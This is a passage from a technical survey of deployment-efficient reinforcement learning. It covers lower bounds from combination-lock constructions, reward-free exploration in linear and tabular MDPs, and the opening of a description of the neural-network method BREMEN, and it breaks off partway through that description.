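The proofs use a combination lock with coin tosses added. Every layer after the start has one core state, where the learner chooses among $d$ actions. Each action leads to a different state in the next layer. One of these is the next core state, and the other $d-1$ are normal states, where the learner has no choice. In a normal state, a coin toss sends the trajectory into a good chain or a bad chain for the remaining steps. The last step gives a reward of 1 in the good chain and 0 in the bad chain, while every earlier step gives 0.5 in every state. All the coins are fair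 except one, which leads to the good chain with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$. The best policy follows the core states to the right layer, then takes the action that leads to the biased coin. Every policy that misses this coin is worse by $\varepsilon$, and the earlier rewards don't help the learner find it.

For the deterministic bound, Huang and colleagues assume the learner knows all the core states. It must still check $(d-1)(H-1)$ coins, and each deterministic policy leads to only one of them. The proof compares this environment with a twin in which every coin is fair. Until the learner deploys the policy that leads to the biased coin, its data have the same distribution in both environments, so they can't help it choose which coin to check next. If it makes fewer than $(d-1)(H-1)/2$ deployments, it therefore names the wrong policy with probability at least 1/10 on some instance. With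 $d=10$ and $H=60$, this threshold is 265.5. The threshold does not depend on the batch size, because repeated tosses of one coin give no information about the others.

A mixture solves this version in a single deployment. It can include one policy for each of the 531 coins, and a million trajectories then give every coin about 1,900 tosses, easily enough to detect a bias of 0.1. For the second bound, Huang and colleagues therefore hide the core states as well and put the biased coin near the end. The proof has three steps:

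1. Average over all possible combinations. Whatever the first policy is, a trajectory gets the first $L-1$ actions right with probability $1/d^{L-1}$, because the policy's probabilities for the different action sequences add up to 1 and each sequence is equally likely to be the right one. The chance that any of $N$ trajectories reaches layer $L$ is therefore at most $N/d^{L-1}$.
2. If no trajectory has passed a certain layer, the data contain no information about the core states beyond it. The learner has to guess again, and the same limit applies to the next $L$ layers.
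3. Set $L=\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil+1$. Each deployment then has at most a $1/H$ chance of advancing by $L$ layers. If the number of deployments is at most $(H-2)/(2\lceil\log_d(NH)\rceil)$, the learner has probably not come near the biased coin and has to guess where it is. It fails with probability at least $1/(2e)$, about 18%.

For $d=10$, $H=60$ and $N=1{,}000{,}000$, the logarithm of $NH$ is about 7.8, which rounds up to 8, so the bound is 60/8, or 7.5 deployments, with constants dropped. With the constants from the proof, it is 3.6. This bound is loose for a lock with ten actions. Using the same numbers directly in the first two steps, with $L=9$, shows that each deployment has at most a 1% chance of advancing nine layers. Six deployments then fail at least 85% of the time, so the learner needs at least seven. The construction also uses up to $2d+1$ features for $d$ actions, and Huang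 and colleagues drop this factor of about two.

In a talk on the paper, Huang and colleagues describe the limit as an information frontier. The learner has explored the layers behind this frontier well, and each deployment can push it forward by only about $\log N$ layers. Earlier work on sample complexity had found that long-horizon problems need not take many more trajectories than problems with a single decision, contrary to a 2018 conjecture that a long horizon makes learning fundamentally harder. The number of deployments needed, however, does grow with the horizon.

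To achieve low regret, a learner must also meet the batch requirement from the bandit schedules. For tabular problems, Yin and colleagues show that regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires at least order $H/\log T+\log\log T$ batches. If the average regret only has to shrink to zero, the lower bound is of order $H/\log T$. Existing algorithms come close to the lower bounds of Huang and colleagues, using order $dH$ deployments with deterministic policies and order $H$ with mixtures of policies.

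### When the rules stay the same at every step

Huang and colleagues show that the horizon can matter even in a stationary problem, where the transition rules are the same at every step, as in many real systems. Each layer of the lock has its own right action, so they make the layer number part of the state, which lets a single set of rules describe the whole lock.

This construction needs separate features for each layer, and the layers have to share the $d$ features available. The lower bound becomes order $d$ for deterministic policies. For arbitrary policies it becomes order

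$$\frac{\min\{d/4,\,H\}}{\lceil\log_{\max\{d/H,\,4\}}(NH)\rceil}.$$

With 600 features and 60 layers, each layer gets ten features and the result is 7.5 again. With ten features in total, the formula gives about 0.2, so it no longer rules out a single deployment. A long horizon therefore requires more deployments in a stationary problem only if the problem also has many features.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The rules never change, but no trajectory begins with most of the bricks gone. A learner must play well enough to reach such positions before it can collect data on them.

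### When only the values are linear

In the lock, the learner can't reach the states it needs, but information can also be missing when every state is within reach. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studies never-ending problems where a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter. The values of the policy in question are assumed to be linear in $d$ known features. This is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP because the transitions need not be linear in those features.

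Zanette otherwise makes the task as easy as possible. The learner chooses a set of state-action pairs to query, and for each one it receives the exact reward and transition probabilities, as if it had infinite data there. It may also choose the queries by naming policies to follow. The only restriction is that it must choose all the queries before it sees any answers.

With a fixed horizon, this would be enough. About $dH$ well-chosen queries determine the values exactly, because the learner can start from the last stage and work backwards. A discounted problem has no last stage. If a query has features $\phi$ and the next state and action have features $\phi^+$, the Bellman equation for the unknown weights $\theta$ is

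$$(\phi-\gamma\phi^+)^\top\theta=r.$$

So the learner gets information about the direction $\phi-\gamma\phi^+$, although it chose only $\phi$. For example, suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and two queries have features $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. In an ordinary regression, these would determine both weights. But if the next features are $(0.79, 0)$ and $(-0.79, 0)$, subtracting 0.9 times the next features from the query features leaves $(0, 0.71)$ in both cases, so the two equations determine the second weight but not the first.

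This cancellation has a limit, because no feature vector is longer than 1. A query with features $(1,0)$ always keeps at least 0.1 in the first direction. In general, a query gives information about a hidden direction if it lies in a small cap around that direction. The learner doesn't know beforehand where the cap is, so its queries have to cover all directions. Four queries are enough in two dimensions, but the number grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. Zanette proves that both evaluating a policy and finding a good one can require exponentially many queries in a single batch.

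A second batch would solve his examples. In the example for finding the best policy, $d$ queries are enough to locate the cap from the transition probabilities. One more query, inside the cap, shows whether a reward is there. Johnson and colleagues point out that these $d+1$ queries fit into two batches, and ask whether two batches are always enough.

They prove that the answer is no. Their construction hides a whole subspace instead of the single direction hidden in Zanette's. If the first batch has fewer queries than an exponential in $d^{1/4}$, a subspace of about $d^{1/4}$ dimensions can remain hidden. The learner finds out from the answers where this subspace is and can aim all its next queries there. But the same argument applies inside the subspace, so about $d^{1/16}$ dimensions remain hidden after the second batch. Ignoring constants, a problem with $10^{16}$ features would have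 10,000 hidden dimensions after one batch, ten after two and fewer than two after three. A learner whose total number of queries is polynomial in $d$ therefore needs at least order $\log\log d$ batches.

In practice this number is very small. The natural $\log\log$ of a million is 2.6, and the constants weaken the result further. For two batches, the proof requires $(d/2)^{1/16}\ge 2^8$, which takes more than $10^{38}$ features. No real system has close to that many, so the theorem is no reason to plan a third batch. It does show that any fixed number of batches is too few for some problem of this kind with enough features.

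The exact number of deployments required is still an open question. Johnson and colleagues show that $d$ queries are enough to evaluate any policy exactly if the learner can send them one at a time and the features cover the whole unit ball. They also note that better results on packing subspaces could raise the lower bound from $\log\log d$ to $\log d$.

Their result for finding the best policy assumes that the learner can query any state directly, as in a simulator. If the learner has to reach states by following policies, as in a real deployment, they prove the bound only for evaluating a policy that is revealed after all the data have been collected. Both results require a discount factor above about 0.87 and infinitely many actions, so neither applies to a clinic choosing between two courses of treatment.

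| | Huang and colleagues | Zanette | Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed, $H$ steps | Infinite, discounted | Infinite, discounted |
| What is linear | Rewards and transitions | Values | Values |
| Data | Sampled trajectories | Exact answers to queries | Exact answers to queries |
| Obstacle | Late layers are hard to reach | One direction cancels out | Many directions cancel out |
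| Batches needed | Order $H/\log_d(NH)$ | More than one | Order $\log\log d$ |

The lock would be easy for a learner that could query any state directly, because it could try all ten actions in all 60 layers with 600 queries in one batch. A simulator that can start in any state removes the obstacle in the first column, but not those in the other two.

### What lowers the budget

A real deployment can come close to this if trajectories begin in many different states. If each one starts in a random layer of the lock, a million trajectories include about 1,700 tries of each action in each layer, and one deployment reveals the whole combination. Huang and colleagues mention that such a starting distribution can reduce the bound in stationary problems, as can being able to reach every state within the first few steps. They don't rely on either condition, because these conditions often fail and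 can make exploration trivial. A clinic can't start a patient at a chosen stage of an illness the way an engineer can start a robot in the middle of a task, but it may admit people at different stages.

A short horizon also helps. Yin and colleagues' lower bound for tabular problems applies only when the number of states $S$ is below $A^{H/2}$. Otherwise a single batch of random actions is enough. One batch is enough for the clinic with ten states, two courses and three stages, since $2^{3/2}$ is about 2.8. For the lock, $A^{H/2}$ is $10^{30}$, so the lower bound applies.

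In discounted problems the effective horizon has a similar influence. Zanette gives a formula for the smallest number of queries that a single batch needs to evaluate a policy in his hardest examples. With ten features it gives:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Queries needed in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | At least 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | At least 6,250 |
| 0.99 | 100 | At least 170 million |

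Nine queries are no obstacle, because the learner has ten weights to find anyway.

Old data can replace some deployments if it reaches far enough into the problem. If earlier operators left records of the first 40 layers of the lock, the learner has 20 layers to open and needs four deployments instead of twelve. If their records include all the states and actions that an optimal policy visits, the learner may need no exploration. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhang and Zanette for problems with a fixed horizon and a table of states. It shows that an existing dataset plus one more batch, collected without adapting during collection, is enough to find a near-optimal policy. The quality of the first dataset matters, though. In the lock, a million random trajectories end around layer 6, and no second batch of that size will get from there to layer 60. The theorem of Johnson and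 colleagues rules out a general guarantee of this kind for discounted problems with linear values and direct queries.

### Are such locks rare?

A practitioner may object that hardly any real task has a single right action at every step. This matters a great deal for the number of deployments. Suppose a random action leads on with probability $p$, and the learner wants about ten trajectories to get through. A million trajectories then pass about $\log(100{,}000)/\log(1/p)$ new layers. For 60 layers:

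| Chance that a random action leads on | Layers per deployment | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 109 | 1 |

If nine out of ten actions are acceptable, about 1,800 of a million random trajectories reach the end in the first deployment, so the objection is largely right about the numbers. Breakout is a milder case than the lock, since many sequences of moves knock out bricks and one poor move need not end the game. It supports the claim that some states appear only late, but not that only one path leads to them.

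The other example from Huang and colleagues, patients who drop out after a failed treatment, is harder to dismiss. Three stages would cause no trouble with a million patients, but the clinic treats 200 at a time. Suppose it assigns the courses at random, and 35% of patients stay on after the full course but only 5% after the brief one. On average a fifth continue past each stage, so 40 patients reach stage 2 and eight reach stage 3, about four for each course. That is too few to tell which course works better at stage 3. But the first group's results do show clearly which course keeps more patients in treatment. If the clinic gives the next group the full course at the first two stages, about 25 of the 200 will reach stage 3.

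## Planning exploration layer by layer

A learner with few deployments can gather data on a layer only after it has learned how to get there. In the combination lock with 60 layers and ten actions in each, suppose the learner already knows the first $h-1$ right actions. It can then deploy a mixture of ten policies, each following the known start of the combination and trying a different action in layer $h$. With 100 trajectories in the deployment, the chance that none tries the right action is about 1 in 38,000. The learner opens the lock with sixty such deployments and 6,000 trajectories in all. Acting at random beyond the known part took only twelve deployments, but twelve million trajectories.

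This plan is called layer-by-layer exploration. Most problems are harder than the lock, because transitions are random and the learner knows the earlier layers only approximately. Several algorithms still find a near-optimal policy in about $H$ deployments, which is close to the lower bound for mixtures.

### One deterministic policy at a time

The first algorithm of Huang and colleagues deploys only deterministic policies. The learner knows the reward function and has to discover the transitions. The algorithm builds on least-squares value iteration, which works backwards through the layers as a planner does, but uses regression on the data in place of the unknown transition probabilities. Its measure of uncertainty about a state and action is $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, which is 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. While the learner is working on layer $h$,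 each deployment has four steps:

1. The learner ignores everything after layer $h$, as if trajectories ended there.
2. Going back from layer $h$ to layer 1, it predicts the value of the next state by regression on the features. It adds the known reward and a bonus, which is $\beta$ times the uncertainty, up to a limit of $H$. The factor $\beta$ is of order $dH$.
3. In every state it picks the action with the highest total. It deploys this policy for $N$ trajectories and acts at random after layer $h$.
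4. It adds up the uncertainty along the first $h$ layers of each new trajectory, takes the average over trajectories and multiplies it by $2\beta$. If the result is at least $\varepsilon h/(2H)$, it stays on layer $h$ for the next deployment. Otherwise it moves on to layer $h+1$, or returns the policy if $h=H$.

The bonus makes the learner try actions it knows little about. In the clinic, the patient whose records covered only the brief course had an effective sample size of about 203 for that course and about 4 for the full one. With $\beta=9$, the bonus is 0.6 for the brief course and is capped at 3 for the full course. The next policy therefore gives such patients the full course, and 200 more records of them taking it reduce the uncertainty about that course from 0.48 to 0.07.

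The test in step 4 also shows how good the policy is. With high probability, the bonus is large enough that the learner never underestimates the best achievable value. The deployed policy's value then falls short of the best by at most the amount the learner overestimated the deployed policy's value, which is at most $2\beta$ times the expected uncertainty along its trajectories. A low test result therefore means the policy is nearly optimal for the first $h$ layers.

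Exploring layer by layer is useful if the work has to stop early. Huang and colleagues note that large batches alone would also produce a near-optimal policy in on the order of $dH$ deployments. But a learner that relied only on large batches and stopped halfway would have no guarantee about any policy. With the layer-by-layer order, a clinic that loses its funding after finishing stage 2 still has a near-optimal plan for the first two stages.

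### Trading deployments for data

The learner can't stay on one layer forever, because the data can surprise it only a limited number of times. Huang and colleagues prove this with a batched version of the elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool for analyzing regression with a bonus. Call a batch surprising in some layer if the average squared uncertainty of its feature vectors there is above a threshold $\tau$. A surprising batch multiplies the determinant of that layer's coverage matrix $\Lambda$ by at least about $N\tau/d$. The determinant starts at 1 and can't exceed $(1+KN/d)^d$. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, the number of surprising batches in each layer is therefore at most

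$$d\cdot\frac{\log(HN)}{\log(N\tau/d)}.$$

If $N$ is large enough, the fraction is at most a constant $c$. Every deployment that fails the test is surprising in at least one layer, so there are at most about $cd$ failures for each of the $H$ layers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any $c\ge 2$ the algorithm finishes within

$$K=c\,dH+1$$

deployments, provided that each has at least

$$N\approx\left(\frac{H^{4c+1}d^{3c}}{\varepsilon^{2c}}\right)^{1/(c-1)}$$

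trajectories, apart from constants and logarithms.

For $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the value of $d/\tau$ is about $10^9$. With $N=10^{19}$, the two logarithms to base 10 are 20 and 10, so $c=2$. With $N=10^{11}$ they are 12 and 2, so $c=6$. The formulas give this exchange:

| $c$ | Deployments $K$ | Trajectories in each, $N$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | $10^{19}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ |
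| 3 | 301 | $10^{14}$ | $3\times10^{16}$ |
| 6 | 601 | $10^{11}$ | $6\times10^{13}$ |
| 11 | 1,101 | $10^{10}$ | $1.1\times10^{13}$ |

Tripling the number of deployments from 201 to 601 makes each batch a hundred million times smaller. After that, more deployments help much less, since $N$ never falls below about $10^9$ in this example. These figures come from an upper bound, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could achieve a better trade-off between deployments and batch size.

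### Exploring before anyone names the reward

With a small change, the algorithm can explore without knowing the reward. The learner uses the uncertainty bonus, divided by $H$, as its reward, so it seeks out states and actions where it has little data. This is called reward-free exploration, and it gathers data good enough to plan for any reward function chosen afterwards, though in linear MDPs the reward must be linear in the features. A clinic could explore this way first, later decide with its patients how much pain relief is worth a given side effect, and then compute a plan for each answer from the same records.

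The number of deployments is still of order $dH$, but the bound on the batch size rises by a factor of about $H^2$ when $c$ is large. For $d=H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $c=6$, the bound rises from $10^{11}$ to about $10^{13.4}$, a factor of about 250.

### Covering a layer with one mixture

A deterministic policy may cover only one new feature direction per deployment, which is why $dH$ includes the factor $d$. A mixture of policies can cover all the directions of a layer in one deployment, but the learner has to choose those policies before it has any data on that layer. This was easy in the lock because the learner could list the ten actions. In a problem with random transitions, it needs to predict which states and features each policy would lead to.

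Huang and colleagues' second algorithm makes this prediction using data from earlier deployments, which show how trajectories move through layers 1 to $h-1$. It estimates the feature covariance matrix of a policy $\pi$ at layer $h$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi\phi^\top]$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of features $i$ and $j$. To estimate each entry, the learner treats this product as a reward earned only at layer $h$ and estimates the policy's value from the old data. This takes six estimates per policy with the clinic's three features and 55 with ten features.

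For each layer, the learner then builds a policy cover, a list of policies that together visit every direction:

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and estimates that policy's covariance matrix.
2. It adds the estimate to a running total, which predicts how well the list so far would cover the layer.
3. It searches for the policy with the highest expected uncertainty under this total, again using only old data.
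4. If that uncertainty is below a threshold, the search ends. Otherwise the learner adds the policy to the list, estimates its covariance matrix and returns to step 2.
5. It deploys an equal mixture of the policies on the list for $N$ trajectories.

Only step 5 needs a deployment, so the algorithm uses $H$ deployments in total. It needs no reward. For $d=H=10$, that is ten deployments, compared with at least 201 for the deterministic version. The clinic would need three, compared with at least 19.

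The learner also rounds its value functions to a fine grid. Without rounding, the search in step 3 could return any of infinitely many policies, and the proof would have to guarantee accurate estimates for all of them.

### Directions that are hard to reach

The number of trajectories the mixture algorithm needs depends on how easily policies can reach each direction. Huang and colleagues measure this by a number $\nu_{\min}$, the reachability coefficient. Its square is

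$$\nu_{\min}^2=\min_{h,\ \|\theta\|=1}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\langle\theta,\phi_h\rangle^2\big].$$

For each direction $\theta$, the formula uses the policy that visits it most, then takes the smallest value across all directions and layers. The coefficient is at most 1. If a state has its own feature and no policy brings more than one in 10,000 patients to that state, $\nu_{\min}$ is at most 0.01.

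The threshold in step 4 is $3\nu_{\min}^2/8$. If the list has missed a direction entirely, some policy still has an expected uncertainty of at least about $0.7\nu_{\min}^2$, so the search continues. But this works only if the errors in the estimates are much smaller than $\nu_{\min}^2$. Suppose at most one patient in 1,000 can reach a certain state. The threshold is then at most 0.000375. If the estimates, made from records on earlier stages, have errors of 0.01, the learner can't tell whether its list covers that state. It may deploy a mixture that never reaches the state, and then have to plan the next stage with no data on it.

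Requiring more accuracy in the earlier layers doesn't solve this by itself. The proof is by induction over layers, so the uncertainty in layer $h$ must end up as low as the level assumed for the earlier layers. In a nearly unreachable direction, the search can miss uncertainty roughly as large as the errors in its estimates. A positive $\nu_{\min}$ sets a fixed level that the errors must get below. Qiao and Wang point out that the learner also has to know $\nu_{\min}$ in advance.

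The total number of trajectories is of order

$$\frac{d^3H^5}{\varepsilon^2\nu_{\min}^2}+\frac{d^7H^3}{\nu_{\min}^{14}}.$$

For $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, both terms equal $10^{10}$ if $\nu_{\min}=1$. If $\nu_{\min}=0.1$, the second term is $10^{24}$, and every further tenfold drop in $\nu_{\min}$ multiplies it by $10^{14}$. If some direction is unreachable, $\nu_{\min}$ is 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

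This seems backwards, because a rarely reached state has little effect on a policy's value. In the clinic, a state that at most one patient in 10,000 can reach changes the average total relief by at most 0.0003, so a learner aiming for an accuracy of 0.1 could safely ignore it. However, Huang and colleagues conjectured that some dependence on reachability was unavoidable in linear MDPs.

### Ignoring rare states in a table

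In tabular problems, ignoring rare states is fairly simple. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) sketch a way to do it in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*. Many agents explore copies of the same environment in parallel, so each agent's run is one trajectory and each learning phase is a deployment. For every state and action in the current layer, the learner assigns $S/\varepsilon^3$ trajectories to the policy most likely to get there. If at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them arrive, it can estimate the transitions well. If fewer do, the state is so rare that leaving it out does little harm.

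For the clinic, with ten states, two courses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this means 10,000 patients for each of 20 combinations. It is enough if 100 of them reach the state. If fewer do, the chance of reaching that state is below about 1%, so all such states together account for at most 10% of patients. This sketch leaves out factors that depend on the horizon.

The tabular method of Qiao and colleagues (2022) uses the same idea with fewer trajectories. It explores each layer twice, so it takes $2H$ deployments, and it needs on the order of $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, or about five million for the clinic. It needs no reachability condition because it sets rare transitions aside. Barnea and colleagues describe the method as computationally inefficient.

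Their own algorithm needs $H$ deployments and only standard planning computations. For each state in the current layer, it computes the policy most likely to reach that state under the current model. If that policy's probability of reaching the state is below $\varepsilon/(2H^2S)$, about 1 in 1,800 for the clinic, the algorithm sends the state to an artificial end state. It then assigns each trajectory a random target among the remaining states and actions.

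To reduce $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the algorithm allows larger errors in states that are harder to reach, because errors in the transitions out of a state matter only in proportion to how often a policy reaches it. But errors in one layer also affect which states seem reachable in the next, and in a careless analysis they could double at every layer. Barnea and colleagues prevent this by comparing the learned model with an intermediate model that has the true transitions but leaves out the same rare states.

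Their bound is of order $S^6H^6A/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories per deployment. For the clinic that is about 146 billion patients in each group, far more than the older method requires. Barnea and colleagues don't know whether working in parallel really requires such high powers of $S$ and $H$ or whether a better proof would give lower ones.

They also show that merging layers reduces the number of deployments. If the learner treats two successive decisions as one, a problem with $H$ layers and $A$ actions becomes one with $H/2$ layers and $A^2$ combined actions. The learner then needs half as many deployments, but each may need about $A$ times as many trajectories, and about $2A$ times as many to fill in the layers it skipped. In the lock, merging five layers at a time gives 100,000 combined actions and twelve deployments, the same twelve that random actions needed.

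### Choosing the mixture as an experiment

For linear MDPs, Qiao and Wang reduce the number of trajectories with a method from experimental design. In a classical regression experiment, the researcher chooses the feature vectors at which to take measurements. A G-optimal design distributes the measurements to minimize the uncertainty of the least certain prediction. With $d$ features and $N$ measurements, it can reduce the squared uncertainty of every prediction to about $d/N$.

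A reinforcement learner can't choose its feature vectors directly. It chooses a policy, which then meets various feature vectors with various probabilities. Qiao and Wang prove that the same limit still holds. If $\Pi$ is a set of policies and some mixture of them covers every direction, there is a mixture $\pi_0$ such that

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi^\top(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\phi\phi^\top])^{-1}\phi\big]\le d.$$

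Deploying $\pi_0$ for $N$ trajectories therefore reduces the average squared uncertainty of every policy in the set to about $d/N$, so one mixture is enough for each layer.

A small example shows why rare directions do no harm here. Suppose policy A always meets the feature vector $(1,0)$, while policy B meets it 90% of the time and $(0,1)$ the other 10%. The best design uses B for every trajectory, so the two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The expression above is then $1/0.9\approx1.1$ for A and $0.9/0.9+0.1/0.1=2$ for B, which is exactly the limit $d=2$. If B met $(0,1)$ only once in a million trajectories, the result for B would still be 2, because the share of data on that direction and B's chance of meeting it would both fall by a factor of a hundred thousand.

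The learner doesn't know these shares, however, and must estimate them from the data on earlier layers. It also can't compare all possible policies, since there are infinitely many. The algorithm therefore has four steps:

1. From the features and the accuracy $\varepsilon$, it constructs a finite set of exploration policies. A smaller set within it contains a nearly optimal policy for every possible linear reward.
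2. For each layer in turn, it estimates the covariance matrices and uncertainties of these policies from the data so far. It then computes the mixture that makes the largest uncertainty as small as possible.
3. It deploys this mixture for $N$ trajectories and goes on to the next layer.
4. When someone names a reward, it estimates the value of every policy in the smaller set and returns the best one.

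The algorithm uses $H$ deployments and on the order of $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories in total. This trajectory count is smaller than the leading term for the mixture algorithm of Huang and colleagues by a factor of $d/\nu_{\min}^2$. The factor $1/\nu_{\min}^2$ disappears because the learner only has to reduce uncertainty about the policies in its set. The factor $d$ disappears because the learner estimates the values of fixed policies instead of adding a bonus to everything.

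Limiting the deployments to $H$ does not increase this leading term. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues had obtained the same $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ without this limit in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022). According to Qiao and Wang, that method may need as many deployments as trajectories in the worst case. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that a learner needs at least order $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories even if it knows the reward from the start. So in the worst case, knowing the reward reduces the number of trajectories needed by at most some factors of $H$.

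The bound of Qiao and Wang has a condition. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest share of the features, measured as an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, that the best exploring mixture gives to any direction in any layer. The guarantee requires $\lambda^*>0$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon$ below about

$$\frac{H(\lambda^*)^2}{d^{7/2}\log(1/\lambda^*)}.$$

The condition is needed because inverting the estimated covariance matrix magnifies its errors. If the true share of a direction is 0.1 and the estimate is off by 0.01, the inverse is about 9 or 11 instead of 10. If the true share is 0.01, the same error makes the inverse 50 or infinite instead of 100.

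When a user wants less accuracy than the condition requires, Qiao and Wang run the algorithm at the required accuracy. This adds a start-up term of order $d^9H^3/(\lambda^*)^4$ to the number of trajectories. The algorithm doesn't need to know $\lambda^*$, but a user who doesn't know it can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

The computation is also infeasible for all but the smallest problems. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the finite set has on the order of $10^{100}$ rules for each layer, and Qiao and Wang know no efficient way to find the best mixture. They suggest describing policies by adjustable parameters and using gradient methods to search for a good mixture, which would give only an approximate solution.

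### Removing the coverage assumption

In *Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) settle the question that Huang and colleagues left open. Their algorithm runs efficiently and uses $H$ deployments in any linear MDP, no matter how hard some directions are to reach. The number of trajectories is polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on $\nu_{\min}$ or $\lambda^*$, which disproves the conjecture that such a dependence is unavoidable.

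The algorithm extends the idea of ignoring rare states to features. In a table, the learner can delete one state's entry without affecting the others, but in a linear MDP many states share the same directions, so the learner has to decide from its data which parts to leave out. Zhang and colleagues shrink the feature vectors that point in rarely visited directions until the average uncertainty stays within a fixed limit. Halving a feature vector halves all its transition probabilities and its reward, as if half of the trajectories ended there with no further reward. The learner therefore undervalues such states and actions, but policies visit them so rarely that this has little effect.

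Estimating and improving policies from old data requires different methods in the shortened problem, and Zhang and colleagues provide them. Their algorithm also keeps separate copies of some statistics, so that the data used to decide what to cut are independent of the data used afterwards.

The bound on the number of trajectories is of order $d^{15}H^{15}/\varepsilon^5$, and Zhang and colleagues list these high powers as a drawback. Barnea and colleagues quote the result with $d^9$ instead of $d^{15}$.

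### What the bounds are good for

The table compares the plans, with constants and logarithms left out. The first one needs to know the reward, while the others are reward-free.

| Plan | Assumption | Deployments | Total trajectories | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, deterministic | Linear MDP, known reward | $c\,dH+1$ | Toward $d^4H^5/\varepsilon^2$ for large $c$ | Efficient |
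| Huang and colleagues, mixture | Linear MDP, $\nu_{\min}>0$ and known | $H$ | $d^3H^5/(\varepsilon^2\nu_{\min}^2)+d^7H^3/\nu_{\min}^{14}$ | Efficient |
| Qiao and colleagues | Table of states | $2H$ | $S^2AH^5/\varepsilon^2$ | Inefficient |
| Barnea and colleagues | Table of states | $H$ | $S^6H^7A/\varepsilon^2$ | Efficient |
| Qiao and Wang | Linear MDP, $\lambda^*>0$ | $H$ | $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2+d^9H^3/(\lambda^*)^4$ | Exponential time |
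| Zhang and colleagues | Linear MDP | $H$ | $d^{15}H^{15}/\varepsilon^5$ | Efficient |

For $d=H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term of Qiao and Wang's bound is $10^9$ trajectories, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues is $10^{35}$. The first figure is misleading because it leaves out the start-up term, and because $\varepsilon=0.1$ is too large for the bound to apply. The shares of ten directions add up to at most 1, so $\lambda^*$ is at most 0.1. The start-up term is then at least $10^{16}$, and $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.00003. If $\lambda^*$ is below about two in a million, the start-up term exceeds $10^{35}$, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues is the smaller of the two.

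These numbers leave out constants and hold for the hardest problem that fits the assumptions, so they are unsuitable for deciding how many patients to enrol. The 60-layer lock, with eleven features per layer, is a small linear MDP. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the leading term of Qiao and Wang gives about $10^{13}$ trajectories. The simple plan at the start of this section needs 6,000, but it can rely on facts about the lock, such as that every transition is deterministic and every mistake is visible at once.

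The bounds are more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows with accuracy. Halving $\varepsilon$ leaves the number of deployments unchanged, but it multiplies the leading term of Qiao and Wang by 4 and the bound of Zhang and colleagues by 32. A clinic with a fixed number of patients can't enlarge its groups to improve accuracy. If the groups are too small, an extra deployment may help more than any refinement of the mixture.

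The design method can also work without its guarantee. The theorem about mixtures holds for any set of policies, as long as some mixture of them covers every direction. Suppose a clinic has twenty treatment plans that its physicians find acceptable. The only unknowns are twenty shares that add up to 1, and standard optimization software can find the best values for them. The clinic can estimate the covariance matrices from earlier groups and give each plan its computed share of the next group. The data will then be about equally good for judging all twenty plans, though they may be of little use for judging other plans.

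### Beyond known features

All the plans for linear MDPs depend on known features, but some results cover learners without them. In a block MDP, the learner sees rich observations such as camera images, each of which can come from only one of a small number of hidden states. Huang and colleagues count two earlier methods for block MDPs, PCID (2019) and HOMER (2020), as using $H$ deployments, though with more data and computation than their own method. FLAMBE (2020) finds exploratory policies by planning in a learned model. It assumes that the true transitions are among a given set of candidate models and that the learner can sample from the learned model.

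For more general functions, such as neural networks, the question is open. Zhang and colleagues list general function approximation as future work. In February 2026, Barnea and colleagues listed large and continuous state spaces as future work too. They believe their exploration method could extend to linear MDPs, with directions in place of states, but they haven't worked it out. The main obstacle is predicting coverage. With linear features, a $d\times d$ matrix describes what a batch contains and what a new policy would add to it. A neural network's features change as it trains, so a matrix computed before a deployment may no longer match the network's features once it trains on the new data.

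## Learning and exploring with neural networks between deployments

A short list of features can't describe a robot with many joints or a game played from screen images. For such tasks, researchers train neural networks on the batches and test by experiment how good a policy they can learn from a few deployments. They usually replace the coverage matrix with an ensemble, which is several networks trained separately to make the same prediction. The networks mostly agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce. Three methods from 2020 to 2022 use ensembles in different ways. BREMEN improves a policy cautiously between deployments, while MUSBO and CASCADE also choose what to explore in the next batch.

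### BREMEN step by step

Matsushima and colleagues built BREMEN around a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and action. With such a model the learner can practise on imagined trajectories, which take computing time but no deployments. It starts with a random policy and repeats six steps:

1. It deploys the current policy for a fixed number of steps, for example 200,000, and adds the batch to its data.
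2. It trains five models of the environment on all the data so far.
3. It trains another network to imitate the policy it has just deployed. This network sees the states in the latest batch and learns to predict the actions taken there, a method called behaviour cloning.
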